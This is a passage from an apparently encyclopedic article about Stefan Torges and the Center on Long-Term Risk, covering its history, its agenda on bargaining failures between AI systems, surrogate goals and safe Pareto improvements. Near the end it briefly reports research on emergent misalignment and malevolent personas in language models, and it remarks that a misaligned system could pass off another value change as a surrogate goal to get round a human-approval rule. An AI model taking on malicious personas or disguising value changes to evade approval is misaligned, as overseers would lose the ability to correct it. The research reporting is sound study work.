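# Stefan Torges and the strategy of the Center on Long-Term Risk

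## Torges's position and the change from the Foundational Research Institute to the Center on Long-Term Risk

Stefan Torges is a nonprofit manager who helped run the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) and then the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a London charity that researches how to prevent futures containing suffering on an astronomical scale. Both organisations belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to benefit others as much as possible. Torges studied philosophy, neuroscience and cognitive science at the University of Magdeburg and ran a fundraising project at EAF. At CLR he mainly handled operations and built up a community of researchers. He published some analysis, but colleagues did most of CLR's research.

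CLR exists to reduce s-risks ("suffering risks"), which are risks of suffering in cosmically significant amounts, relative to the suffering expected in the future. Because the comparison is with expected future suffering, a catastrophe could be enormous by historical standards and still not count as an s-risk. Simon Knutsson, a philosopher who once worked for CLR's predecessor, points out that s-risks overlap only partly with existential risks. Human extinction, for example, is an existential catastrophe that need not involve much suffering. A reader asked the Effective Altruism Foundation whether suffering on this scale mostly presupposes artificial minds that can feel. The foundation answered yes in the comments under its plans for 2020, but allowed that there might be causes nobody has thought of.

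Staff at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) think s-risks will most likely arise through transformative AI, meaning AI advanced enough to radically change the course of civilisation. CLR's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* argues that powerful AI agents could lock in a future shaped by goals that permit astronomical suffering. The guide adds that aligning AI systems with human intent appears neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent this.

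EAF was a Swiss nonprofit that once ran projects on global health, farm animals, wild animals and the growth of the effective altruism movement. Its research project on s-risks, founded in 2013, was called the Foundational Research Institute (FRI) until March 2020, when EAF renamed it the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). CLR initially remained legally part of EAF. According to CLR's *Transparency* page, its operations moved to an independent British charity at the end of 2021, and EAF ceased operations in 2025.

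### Titles and dates

The fullest dated list of Torges's jobs is a directory profile, The Org's *Stefan Torges*, which is a weaker source than CLR's own papers. It lists him as executive director of Raising for Effective Giving, EAF's project for raising money from professional poker players, from December 2016 to December 2018, and as CLR's Director of Operations from November 2018 to June 2023. The second entry omits that CLR did not yet have that name in 2018 and that Torges was a co-executive director of EAF in 2019. The organisers of a conference talk he gave in 2019 introduced him with that title, and Knutsson (2019) used it in November. Jonas Vollmer, a co-founder, was also a co-executive director.

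In 2020, Alfredo Parra, the chief operating officer, and Daniel Kestenholz, a part-time operations analyst, left the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). Torges and Amrit Sidhu-Brar, a part-time newcomer, took over their duties. According to CLR's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, this did not fully make up for the departures, and CLR recruited another person to help. Vollmer left in June 2020. CLR's staff wrote in the same review that they were trying out "a new person as our Director", but did not name the person. Nothing identifies that person as Torges, and "new" would be an odd description of him, since he already shared the leadership of the parent organisation.

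In 2021 Torges replaced Vollmer as a manager of the CLR Fund, which makes grants to outside researchers. That year CLR also restructured to give wide authority to a group of lead researchers, according to its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*. Torges was not a lead researcher, but he served with them on the senior management team. CLR's *Annual report and financial statements* (2022) describes his job as leading operations and community building.

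The Center on Long-Term Risk's next *Annual report and financial statements* (2023) gives his title as Director of Operations and records that he resigned in June 2023. He returned as a trustee in July, on the 2nd according to one annual report and on the 3rd according to the other and the Charity Commission's register, *Trustees CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK*. He is still one of six trustees listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* page. As a trustee, he has a say in the charity's leadership and structure, which the board chooses.

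Torges also worked as a funder. According to *Stefan Torges*, a profile by his current employer, Forethought, he oversaw more than $20 million in AI safety grants as managing director of Macroscopic Ventures. The Org lists him in the same role at Polaris Ventures from May 2021 to June 2023, and Polaris was almost certainly the same body under an earlier name. If those dates are right, he helped manage CLR and one of its funders at the same time. CLR had disclosed the affiliation, and its trustees state that a conflict-of-interest policy governs all the charity's decisions. In February 2024 he became head of fellowship at Non-Trivial, which runs a research programme for teenagers. He is now head of strategic initiatives at Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI.

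### The change of strategy and the new name

EAF's original task was to coordinate effective altruists in the German-speaking countries. In 2018 it handed that work to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and local groups. By its own account, it was still "substantially uncertain" about its strategic goals at the end of that year. In 2019 it settled on one mission, to build a global community of researchers and professionals working to reduce s-risks.

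EAF continued some of its older projects. It kept raising money from poker players but decided not to expand this work. It also looked for a successor to run its service for tax-deductible donations, because the service's estimated net benefit was small. The service had passed on about $2.5 million to other charities in 2018, but EAF estimated that donors would have given all but $400,000 of this anyway. After expenses and opportunity costs, it put the net benefit at $57,851. In 2019 EAF had a considerable success in a field it was leaving, when a ballot initiative it had launched led the city of Zurich to raise its development budget from $3 million to $8 million a year.

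EAF listed several problems caused by the narrowing among its mistakes that year. Managers had not foreseen how much the turn to research would change everyone's daily work. They had to put extra effort into the German handover after it was supposedly complete. Researchers wrote internal drafts that satisfied their colleagues but fell short of the goal for finished written work.

In late 2019 EAF moved its headquarters from Berlin to Primrose Hill in London, with a team of six. EAF said the move would make it easier to attract and keep staff and would bring the team close to other researchers in London and Oxford. It gave up free office space and took on London living costs. Some supporters thought the decision was careless, which EAF blamed on how it had communicated the move.

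The new name followed on 6 March 2020. In its announcement, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) gave separate reasons for dropping each old name. Outsiders, and by then the staff too, found "Foundational Research Institute" confusing and grandiose for so small a group. British law protects the term "institute", and the word suggested academic publishing, although the group also made grants, held workshops and advised people on careers. "Effective Altruism Foundation" described movement-building work that the organisation no longer did, and was easy to confuse with the Centre for Effective Altruism, especially now that both were in Britain. EAF kept the name for its legal entities to save effort.

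Staff and community members collected more than 600 candidate names and narrowed them down, but the final choice came from a brainstorming session of the core team. They deliberately left out "suffering" because, in their experience, academics and others outside effective altruism associated the word with direct charity or activism on present-day causes. They hoped "risk" would convey some of the meaning and that the tagline and mission statement could state the rest. However, a stranger cannot tell from the neutral name how CLR differs from other groups worried about the long-term future.

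Torges very probably had a say in the change, since he had been co-executive director a few months earlier, and he may well have sat in on the brainstorming. The Org also lists him as a visiting fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute from January to April 2020, but he could still have taken part. Vollmer wrote the announcement, which is not among the posts by stefan.torges on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, although those posts include CLR's later annual reviews and fundraising appeals. EAF's plans for 2020, which announced the coming change of name, name Torges only as one of six people thanked for feedback on the text. The main evidence for his involvement is therefore his rank, which does not show that he proposed the change or decided on it.

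### The study of disruptive research teams

A long study that Torges published in May 2019, partly as work for EAF, links him more firmly to the reorganisation. He wanted to know what makes some research teams "disruptive", meaning that they have an outsized impact on their field or on society. He found little academic work on that question, so he used two broader sources and added his own case studies.

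One source was a 1992 literature review in which Bland and Ruffin drew twelve characteristics of productive research groups from studies published between 1963 and 1990. The other was a 2009 meta-analysis by Hülsheger, Anderson and Salgado. They pooled 104 independent studies with about 50,000 participants and measured how strongly each of fifteen team features correlates with innovation at work. The seven cases were the RAND Corporation, the Santa Fe Institute, Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, Bell Labs, Lockheed's Skunk Works, the Los Alamos Laboratory, and the partnership of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky.

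In the meta-analysis, shared vision had the highest correlation with innovation, at .493, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Communication with outsiders came next at .475, then support for innovation, which covers money and equipment as well as encouragement, at .470. The correlation was .358 for communication within the team and .172 for team size, and conflict over tasks had no significant relation to innovation. The correlations varied widely between settings. For vision, the range meant to cover 80 per cent of settings runs from .130 to .856, so a clear vision may matter a great deal in one kind of team and very little in another.

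Torges acknowledged weaknesses in this evidence. Neither academic source was about disruptive teams, and the meta-analysis covered all kinds of workplace teams. Team members had almost always rated their own teams, which invites bias because people on a successful team may remember its vision as clearer than it was. He had chosen the seven cases by asking around and reading books about famous groups, and he had no unsuccessful groups for comparison, so a reader cannot tell whether the features the cases share caused their success or were also present in forgotten failures. He wrote that the research field as a whole did not seem particularly reliable to him.

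He ended with lessons for his own organisation, EAF. He thought it should keep a high bar for hiring researchers, give them freedom and operational support, and put more effort into psychological safety, the sense that one can voice dissent without losing standing. He had become more doubtful about academic posts without tenure because of their incentives and duties. He also criticised EAF for having nobody who excelled at both leadership and research, though it had people who excelled at each. Many of its researchers worked remotely, which he now thought had greater drawbacks than he had previously believed, so he recommended a research office.

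EAF's leaders singled out these two criticisms in their review of the year. They wrote that the study had taught them to address their "lack of research leadership" and to bring their research staff physically closer together. In the same document they said they hoped that Jesse Clifton, a statistics doctoral student and the main author of the new research agenda on conflict between AI systems, would become lead researcher in mid-2020, and that they expected some of the remote researchers to join the London office. By March 2020 Clifton was research director. This is the best-documented case of Torges's writing influencing EAF's decisions, but he had thought a suitable leader would be hard to hire and preferred to let existing staff gain experience. EAF also said it chose London for recruitment and collaboration, and did not mention his study.

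The two lessons that EAF singled out, on leadership and shared offices, also rest on the weaker part of his evidence. The meta-analysis examined neither, and the strong correlations in his evidence concern other findings. Torges said that his view of leadership depended largely on intuitive plausibility, with the review and the cases as support. His evidence for shared offices predates modern electronic communication. Still, neither lesson is implausible for a group of half a dozen people with no senior researcher.

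### The communication guidelines

Torges was more directly involved in a disputed agreement about how people should write about s-risks. EAF's leaders believed that people concerned mainly with s-risks and those concerned mainly with existential risks had collaborated little until 2018, despite much common ground. To bring the two groups together, EAF worked with Nick Beckstead, then a program officer at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder of effective altruist causes. The collaboration produced two documents, one for each group.

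Beckstead's half, the *Beckstead Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, encouraged authors in the wider community to mention concerns important to the s-risk side, such as flawed futures and s-risks. The other half, *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)* by Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), addressed effective altruists who focus on reducing long-term suffering. It asked them to write about pessimistic views with more nuance: to consider stressing moral uncertainty and cooperation between value systems, to focus on practical questions where possible, and to anticipate misreadings. An obvious danger was that a reader persuaded that the future holds mostly suffering might conclude that it would be better if there were no future. EAF said it felt responsible for making sure that people drawn in by its writings would share its commitment against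 violence.

The document dates from March 2019 and lists Vollmer, Torges, Lukas Gloor and David Althaus as its authors. Readers had to ask Torges before sharing it, so he was the natural person to question. On 2 November 2019, Knutsson sent him a list of questions and asked whether he could publish the answers. Ten days later, Knutsson put an account of the exchange online.

In a longer critique, Knutsson linked the two non-public documents to a $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy and presented the affair as an example of research being censored and debate suppressed behind the scenes. EAF's own account supports part of this. Its leaders wrote that they expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and they gave the Open Philanthropy grant as an instance. This connects the guidelines to the grant but does not show that Open Philanthropy made the grant conditional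 on them. In the EA Forum discussion of *Problems in effective altruism and what to do about them*, one commenter called Knutsson's critique petty and thought it very reasonable to have guidelines against encouraging people to end the world.

A reader of EAF's plans for 2020 objected more calmly that the bargain was lopsided. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally already regards an s-risk as a disaster, so that person gives up nothing by mentioning it. But the guidelines encouraged suffering-focused authors to include some of the best arguments against their own moral position and to mention how widely effective altruists accept those arguments. EAF replied that both documents recommended acknowledging moral uncertainty, that balanced arguments persuade more people, and that most of the feedback had been favourable. The reader accepted much of this but still saw a difference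 in what each side had to do, which seems right. EAF had a fair case that its side gained from the deal, but its side could gain and still concede more.

EAF conceded on procedure, admitting that it had not sought feedback systematically enough and should have published the full text sooner. It made both documents public in December 2019. It had promised to reassess the arrangement at the end of 2020 but postponed this to 2021. After talking to Open Philanthropy's staff, CLR extended its commitment until at least the end of 2022. It acknowledged that it had not given the review the resources it wanted to, and it planned a more thorough one.

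By then CLR had another reason to say little in public. In its annual report for 2021, which Torges posted on the EA Forum in February 2022, CLR said that drawing more attention to s-risks could be harmful, so much of its research remained unpublished. The worry makes sense for a group that studies how threats and malice might cause extreme suffering. But the policy also means that outsiders must take much of CLR's research progress on trust, and CLR acknowledged that it made an informative public review of that progress difficult.

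## The research agenda on conflict between AI systems, and surrogate goals

CLR published its main research agenda in full, first as a series of posts in December 2019 and then as a single document in January 2020. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) lists questions that researchers could study now to keep powerful AI systems from fighting or extorting one another later.

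Jesse Clifton was the agenda's primary author. Lukas Gloor's notes fed into the parts on strategy and on human overseers, and Caspar Oesterheld's into the part on surrogate goals. Drafts by Oesterheld, Daniel Kokotajlo and Johannes Treutlein became the part on rational agency. Clifton thanks 22 people for comments, including Torges, but nothing suggests that Torges contributed to the theory. On 17 January 2020 Torges posted a link to the agenda on the EA Forum. The post, Effective Altruism Foundation's *EAF Research agenda*, gave his email address for questions and for people who wanted to work on the topic.

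### Why conflict came first

The preface, which the Effective Altruism Foundation quoted in its plans for 2020, lists three ways s-risks might arise: malevolence, accident and conflict. Conflict is described as among the most important, tractable and neglected of these, and strategic threats against altruistic values as possibly among the largest sources of expected suffering. The preface offers little support for the claim about threats beyond the Cold War, as a past case of threats endangering civilisation, and the expectation that the damage will grow with the power of the parties.

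A better argument is that threats can give an AI system a reason to cause suffering. A system that is merely indifferent to people otherwise has little reason to do so, because causing suffering rarely helps it achieve other goals. A threatener gains most by threatening whatever the target most wants to avoid, and for a target with altruistic values that may well be suffering. This makes conflict a plausible route to an s-risk, but does not establish how likely that route is. Anyone who does not rank s-risks far above other catastrophes could reasonably prefer to work on indifferent systems.

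EAF considered several other topics very important but left them out of the agenda because they did not fit its scope. These included malevolence and "near misses", in which an attempt to give AI human values goes slightly but disastrously wrong.

### How bargaining fails

A bargaining failure is an outcome in which every party ends up much worse off than under an agreement they could have reached. A simple model is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other. In Clifton's version, a driver who swerves alone loses 1 and the other gains 1, but if neither swerves, each loses 10. If each driver expects the other to swerve, both keep going and crash.

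Real opponents can also talk, which makes it less obvious why rational ones would fight. Clifton starts from three explanations that the political scientist James Fearon gave in 1995. The parties may be unable to commit credibly to a settlement, they may have private information and a motive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to divide what they are fighting over. Robert Powell, another political scientist, argued that this last problem need not lead to war. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each, the first would win a war with probability 0.6, and war would cost each side 20. War is then worth 40 to the first country and 20 to the second. If they agree on the odds, they can instead run a trusted simulation of the war and abide by the result, which is worth 60 to the first and 40 to the second on average. That leaves credibility and private information as the more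 likely causes of war, and much of the agenda is about them.

On strategy and governance, Clifton asks how many actors will control powerful AI. A single dominant actor would have nobody to fight, but research on international relations suggests that this would not necessarily be safer. Clifton also worries about commitment races, as in the game of Chicken, where a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins unless the other driver has just done the same. Transparency might help by letting each side see the other's commitment coming, but it could also hurt, since throwing out the wheel works only if the other driver can see it. Clifton acknowledges that research on commitment might make threats more effective.

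The part on credibility begins with the point that a rational target can ignore a one-off threat, because carrying it out after a refusal would only leave the threatener worse off. The threat becomes credible if the threatener can bind itself in advance, which may be easy for AI systems that can inspect each other's code. The same ability could also help them cooperate. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to another program. Clifton asks what happens when the code is only partly visible, or when a machine's physical action might not match its program's output.

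To keep bargaining peaceful, Clifton suggests that each side commit to carrying out its threat only if the other rejects a particular split of the prize. This fails if the two sides calculate different splits. CLR researchers later analysed this difficulty as the mixed-motive coordination and prior selection problems.

The next two parts are more empirical. One concerns agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. Such agents could agree on a measure of joint welfare, watch for cheating and punish it, but Clifton regards permanent punishment as extremely dangerous and looks for more forgiving rules. The other concerns humans who supervise AI systems or use them as delegates. People often reject an unfair split of money even when refusing leaves them with nothing, so a theory that assumes perfectly rational bargainers may predict their behaviour badly.

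The last and most speculative part of the agenda covers decisions made with limited computing power and decisions that are correlated without any causal link. Clifton borrows an example based on the work of the writer Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people each choose, without talking, between giving every other participant $2 and taking $5 for themselves. Each receives $38 if everyone gives, but only $5 if everyone takes. Someone who expects the others to reason the same way may treat their own choice as evidence of what the others will choose, and therefore give. Clifton considers whether AI systems could cooperate like this even when they are too far apart for any signal to pass between them, and acknowledges that the idea faces many unsolved problems.

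### Surrogate goals

The agenda's most distinctive proposal for dealing with threats, the use of surrogate goals, predates the agenda. Tobias Baumann published it in 2017 in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* and credited Oesterheld with the original idea. In his example, Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can extort her by threatening to kill her. She therefore changes her goals so that she cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now demand money by threatening to make the sphere. Alice may still pay, but if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes the sphere and Alice stays alive.

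In a hypothetical example, a target facing a threat concedes 20 with probability 0.8. Otherwise the threatener carries out the threat, and the target loses 100 while the threatener loses 5. The target's expected loss is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 100 = 36, and the threatener's expected gain is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 5 = 15. If a surrogate goal takes the harm from the carried-out threat and nothing else changes, the target loses only the concessions, which average 16. The threatener's expected gain is still 15, so it has no reason to object.

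| What the threatener targets | Target's real expected loss | Threatener's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| The real goal | 36 | 15 |
| The surrogate, with behaviour unchanged | 16 | 15 |
| The surrogate, if carrying out the threat costs 10 | 16 | 14 |
| The surrogate, if the target concedes half the time | 10 | 7.5 |
| The surrogate, if the target always concedes | 20 | 20 |

A threatener would avoid the surrogate in the third and fourth rows, which look good for the target, and go back to threatening the real goal, where it expects 15. In the last row the threatener gains more than before, so extortion becomes more attractive and the target may face more of it. The surrogate must therefore be no harder to threaten than the real goal, and the target's willingness to concede must stay the same. Baumann calls such a change threatener-neutral. Clifton makes the surrogate very slightly easier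 to threaten, so that the threatener has a reason to prefer it.

The threatener must also believe that the surrogate goal is real. If Bob thinks Alice is only pretending to care about the sphere, he will threaten her life as before. The new goal must also not distract Alice from her other goals, which is why Baumann chose an object that almost never occurs naturally. A more elegant version would switch the goal on only in response to a threat, but then the agent would need a reliable way to tell threats from ordinary trade.

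These requirements conflict. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that observers learn what an agent values largely from what it does. An agent that never uses resources to prevent platinum spheres gives them little reason to think it cares. It could waste some resources to prove the point, or its designers could make its goals open to inspection, which might be possible for software though not for people. Private information is a further problem. If only the threatener knows what resources each threat would take to carry out, the target cannot match the surrogate threat exactly to the original. It can make the surrogate more attractive to threaten, to be safe, but this invites more extortion. Baumann (2019) models this trade-off quantitatively in *Surrogate goals and private information*.

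Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, raised a more basic objection, that the modified agent would change its goals again. Once Alice truly dreads the sphere, she has the same reason to protect this new goal with a second surrogate, or to delete it. Baumann replies that she could commit to making no further changes, or could follow a decision theory that selects the best overall policy in advance and so needs no change of goals. This answers the objection in principle, but nobody knows how best to build such a commitment, as Baumann admits, and a ban on all later changes could also block a good one. Clifton still lists the problem as open, because each new surrogate has to be a little easier to threaten than the last, and a chain of them could add up to a large concession.

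### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, generalize the idea mathematically. Several principals each have a representative, whose skill they trust, play a game for them. By default, each principal tells their representative to play as well as possible. The principals could instead agree on instructions that rule out some strategies and change the payoffs the representatives pursue. These instructions are a safe Pareto improvement if they leave every principal at least as well off, however the original game would have gone. The principals don't have to estimate how likely each outcome was or agree on what a fair outcome would be.

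The guarantee assumes that players never choose an action that is worse than some alternative whatever the others do, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example with a variant of Chicken. If both players dare, each gets −9. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the one who swerves gets 1. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. Swerving is always better for the second player than conceding, so under the first assumption the second player never concedes.

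Before playing, the two sign a binding agreement that treats their choices only as tokens. If the first player's token is "dare" and the second's is "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays back 3, so they get 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. If both tokens are "dare", a lottery decides between a real crash and mutual swerving, and each gets −2 on average. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the differences between outcomes are all halved. This gives neither player a new reason to be bolder or more cautious, and nobody does worse in any outcome.

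Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested how often such agreements exist in randomly generated games. Letting the players pay each other made the agreements considerably more common and more valuable than they were under earlier methods. If the players can also sell an outsider a contract that pays according to the tokens, an improvement exists in nearly every game except those where the players only compete over a fixed total. These results assume that the players can sign binding agreements, which rivals with no common authority may be unable to do.

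Even a change that benefits everyone can fail if one party would rather not agree to it. A player who knows that a failed negotiation will end in a simulated war has less to fear from demanding too much. Anthony DiGiovanni, Clifton and Nicolas Macé address this problem in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). In their model, each player submits a program that can read the others' programs. When the original strategies would have led to a wasteful outcome, the programs renegotiate and replace it with one that is better for everyone. The paper identifies conditions under which each player individually prefers to take part, and under which no player ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the others' demands.

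The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), in its April 2026 agenda on safe Pareto improvements, lists three demanding conditions that it wants to relax or understand better: the players commit simultaneously, they do not expect opponents who refuse the scheme to bargain harder against those who accept it, and they can verify how an opponent's program would have responded to other programs. CLR also reports that one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it offers a fallback outcome unconditionally, which invites exploitation. The theory shows that rational agents could choose these arrangements under certain conditions, but it is unknown whether real AI systems would meet them.

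### Tests in language models

The first experiments on surrogate goals in language models appeared in April 2026. For *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens the model's user. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys a directory listing. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The researchers wanted the model to give in to the second threat exactly as often as it had to the first.

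A prompt that explained surrogate goals and instructed the model to adopt one worked poorly. Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, worked best. A three-step procedure worked almost as well. The model first checks whether a text contains a surrogate threat, then translates it into the ordinary threat, and finally responds to the translation in a new conversation. The new conversation matters because the model might give in less often if the earlier text showed that the threat was harmless, and it is supposed to respond to both kinds of threat in the same way.

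The researchers also tested for side effects in 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody makes a threat. The three-step procedure shifted the models' choices by about 1 to 5 percentage points, while fine-tuning shifted them by about 9. Overall, the three-step procedure had the fewest side effects.

These results are encouraging on two of the conditions, unchanged concessions and non-interference. The experiment didn't test belief, because no threatener had to decide whether the surrogate was genuine. The scenarios were also designed so that both threats took equal resources, and the models could only give in or refuse. Without special instructions, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, so the prompts had to tell them not to. The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024 and used GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus for other tests, and current models may behave quite differently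 from these older ones.

### CLR's research in 2025 and 2026

Clifton stepped down as CLR's executive director in January 2025. A month later, *2025 Plans* (Taylor and Cook, 2025) committed most of CLR's research effort to experiments on language models. Taylor and Cook wanted CLR to become a recognised leader in one area and to work more closely with AI companies and the wider safety community. CLR considered studying how models behave in long interactions with each other, which was close to Clifton's agenda, but chose to focus on personas, the characters and preferences that models acquire in training.

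By the time of the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), this work had produced several papers on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour becomes malicious more broadly. CLR's staff collaborated on the original paper. They also led work on inoculation prompting, a technique for steering what a model generalises from its training, which Anthropic found effective against emergent misalignment. According to CLR's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the team has since made malevolent personas the main subject of its experiments, although EAF had left malevolence out of the agenda in 2019.

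DiGiovanni leads the second research stream, on safe Pareto improvements. CLR expects that advanced AI systems will probably adopt these without help, which weakens the case for promoting them. CLR still sees a need for the work because early systems or their developers might rule out the option by mistake. For example, if developers forbade an AI system to change its values without human approval, and a war then killed everyone who could approve, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. CLR suggests an exception for surrogate goals when no human is reachable, and thinks the added risk would be minimal. That seems optimistic, since a misaligned system could describe some other change of values as a surrogate goal.

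The stream is small, and CLR says that very limited capacity holds it back. CLR held a workshop in February 2026, published the new agenda in April and has begun to test whether models make commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements. Of its eight summer fellows in 2026, six worked on personas and one on safe Pareto improvements. In August it planned a four-week online course, partly to find people to hire.

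Peaceful bargaining is the part of Clifton's agenda that has continued most fully. Surrogate goals and Powell's simulated war are the two main examples in the 2026 agenda, and much of its theory comes from the study of programs that read each other's code. Work on correlated decisions also continues, mainly as advice on how AI systems and their overseers can avoid serious mistakes. Experiments on current AI now use language models instead of the simpler learning agents that Clifton discussed, though CLR has also investigated whether training on games with a fixed total makes models spiteful. There is no separate stream for the proposed experiments on how people bargain with machines, or for the questions about how many actors will control powerful AI and how to govern them. Those questions are the part of Clifton's agenda closest to Torges's own 2021 article.

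## Torges's case for coordination between AI developers

In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, which CLR published in March 2021, Torges argues that the developers of transformative AI should agree, before they deploy their systems, on how those systems will bargain with each other. He covers everything from the problem to possible policies, and warns that he treats these topics in less depth as a result, since he mainly wanted to encourage further work. The EA Forum post that linked to the article (stefan.torges 2021) opened with an advertisement for jobs and fellowships at CLR and drew no comments.

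Torges thanks Clifton for "substantial contributions" without specifying them. Clifton had already written about the article's central theory. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton 2020), published eleven months earlier, describes versions of both problems Torges relies on. The article's analysis of what developers would do about these problems goes well beyond that post and is probably Torges's main contribution.

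### Why capable systems might fail to agree

Torges begins by claiming that it is not enough for each AI system to do what its developer wants. He draws an analogy to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the American and Soviet governments came close to nuclear war even though both regarded it as a catastrophe and each would probably have preferred to surrender completely. He doubts that a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev would have been safe either, because two problems remain however intelligent the bargainers are.

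One is the mixed-motive coordination problem, in which two agents must settle on the same one of several efficient agreements but each prefers a different one. The standard example is the game Bach or Stravinsky. Two friends want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Suppose each gets 3 if they go together to their own favourite, 2 if they go together to the other concert, and 0 if they go alone. If they choose without talking, one equilibrium is for each to go to their own favourite with probability 0.6. They then meet with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, and each expects 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, whereas agreeing on either concert would have given each of them at least 2.

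The friends could toss a coin, which would give each 2.5 on average. But Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* that this answer is obvious only because the game is symmetric. In their asymmetric version, meeting at Bach gives one player 4 and the other 1, while meeting at Stravinsky gives each 2. Bach has the higher total, Stravinsky gives the worse-off player more, and a coin toss maximises the product of the two average payoffs, which is also a respectable standard of fairness. Two systems can therefore both be reasonable and still fail to coordinate because they follow different standards.

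Torges imagines a serious conflict in which one AI system proposes a division of territory that the other must accept or fight over. Fighting seems irrational, but a system that accepts anything is easy to exploit. The responding system's developers may therefore have committed it to refusing unfair offers, or it may have picked up the habit in training or by imitating people. If the proposer has a different idea of what is unfair, they fight. Torges adds that highly destructive weapons or irrevocable commitments could prevent the two sides from fighting only a limited war and then negotiating again.

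In the prior selection problem, agents start from different beliefs about each other's private information, so they misjudge threats and offers. Suppose a target would lose 10 by giving in to a threat and 100 if the threat were carried out. The target should give in only if it sees more than a 10 per cent chance that the threat is real. A threatener who assumes the target puts that chance at 50 per cent will commit to the threat and expect the target to give in. If the target actually puts it at 5 per cent, it will think the threat is a bluff and refuse, and both will suffer. If both had known that they shared the same estimate, the threatener would have foreseen the refusal.

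Experience may not correct such mistakes. In *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, Clifton uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a pot of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. A player who refuses small shares may dislike unfairness or may want a reputation for toughness. Both motives can lead to the same refusals, so the proposer cannot tell them apart by observation until a final round, when reputation no longer matters. In that round of Clifton's example, a player moved mainly by fairness refuses anything below 15 per cent, and one moved mainly by reputation refuses anything below 5 per cent. A proposer who is 90 per cent sure of the reputation motive does best to offer about 5 per cent, which yields 85.5 per cent of the pot on average, compared with 85 per cent from the safer offer of 15 per cent. If the proposer is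 wrong about the motive, both players get nothing. Clifton acknowledges that the example depends on a confident but false belief, since at even odds the proposer would make the safer offer.

### Evidence from people and learning agents

Torges expects these failures mainly between systems that different developers have trained separately. Training rewards a system for reaching agreement with its training partners, and a rival developer's system may be quite unlike them. He compares this to people who grew up in different cultures. In a study of the ultimatum game by Joseph Henrich and colleagues, average offers from Western university students usually ranged from 42 to 48 per cent of the pot, while averages across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent.

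This evidence is only suggestive. A meta-analysis that Torges also cites found systematic cultural differences in how people respond to offers but not in the offers themselves, which fits poorly with the figures from the small-scale societies. Most studies of games between people from different cultures find that players cooperate less with people from another culture than with people from their own. Torges gives this finding little weight because distrust of strangers could explain it without any clash of norms.

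Stastny and colleagues, including Clifton, tested the claim more directly in experiments that were still under way when Torges wrote. They trained simple learning agents on four games. Two of these, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, have one obvious way to cooperate. The other two are lopsided bargaining games. In one, two agents repeatedly play the version of Bach or Stravinsky described above, and in the other, they collect coins on a grid. Some agents learned by a method called LOLA, in which each takes account of how its behaviour changes what the other learns. Others pursued an explicit standard of joint welfare and punished partners that seemed to be cheating. The researchers then compared agents that had trained together with agents that had trained separately.

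Separately trained agents typically cooperated when there was one obvious way to do so. In the bargaining games, they did somewhat worse than agents trained together even if they followed the same standard, and much worse if one maximised the total payoff while the other also tried to limit inequality. The LOLA agents had no explicit standard, but separate training runs settled on different efficient outcomes, and agents from different runs clashed. In the coin game, some agents treated a partner's different standard of fairness as cheating and punished it.

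The team also built agents that could switch standards when they detected that a partner was following a different one. In the concert game, these agents failed to coordinate only when they had no acceptable standard in common. However, a flexible agent ends up following the standard of a partner that won't switch. Each developer therefore has some reason to build a system that won't switch, though the risk of total failure is a reason not to. The results support Torges's view that separate development can be enough to cause failure. They are weaker evidence about powerful AI, because these agents were simple, had access to each other's payoffs and had no language in which to negotiate.

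### Why developers might do better than their systems

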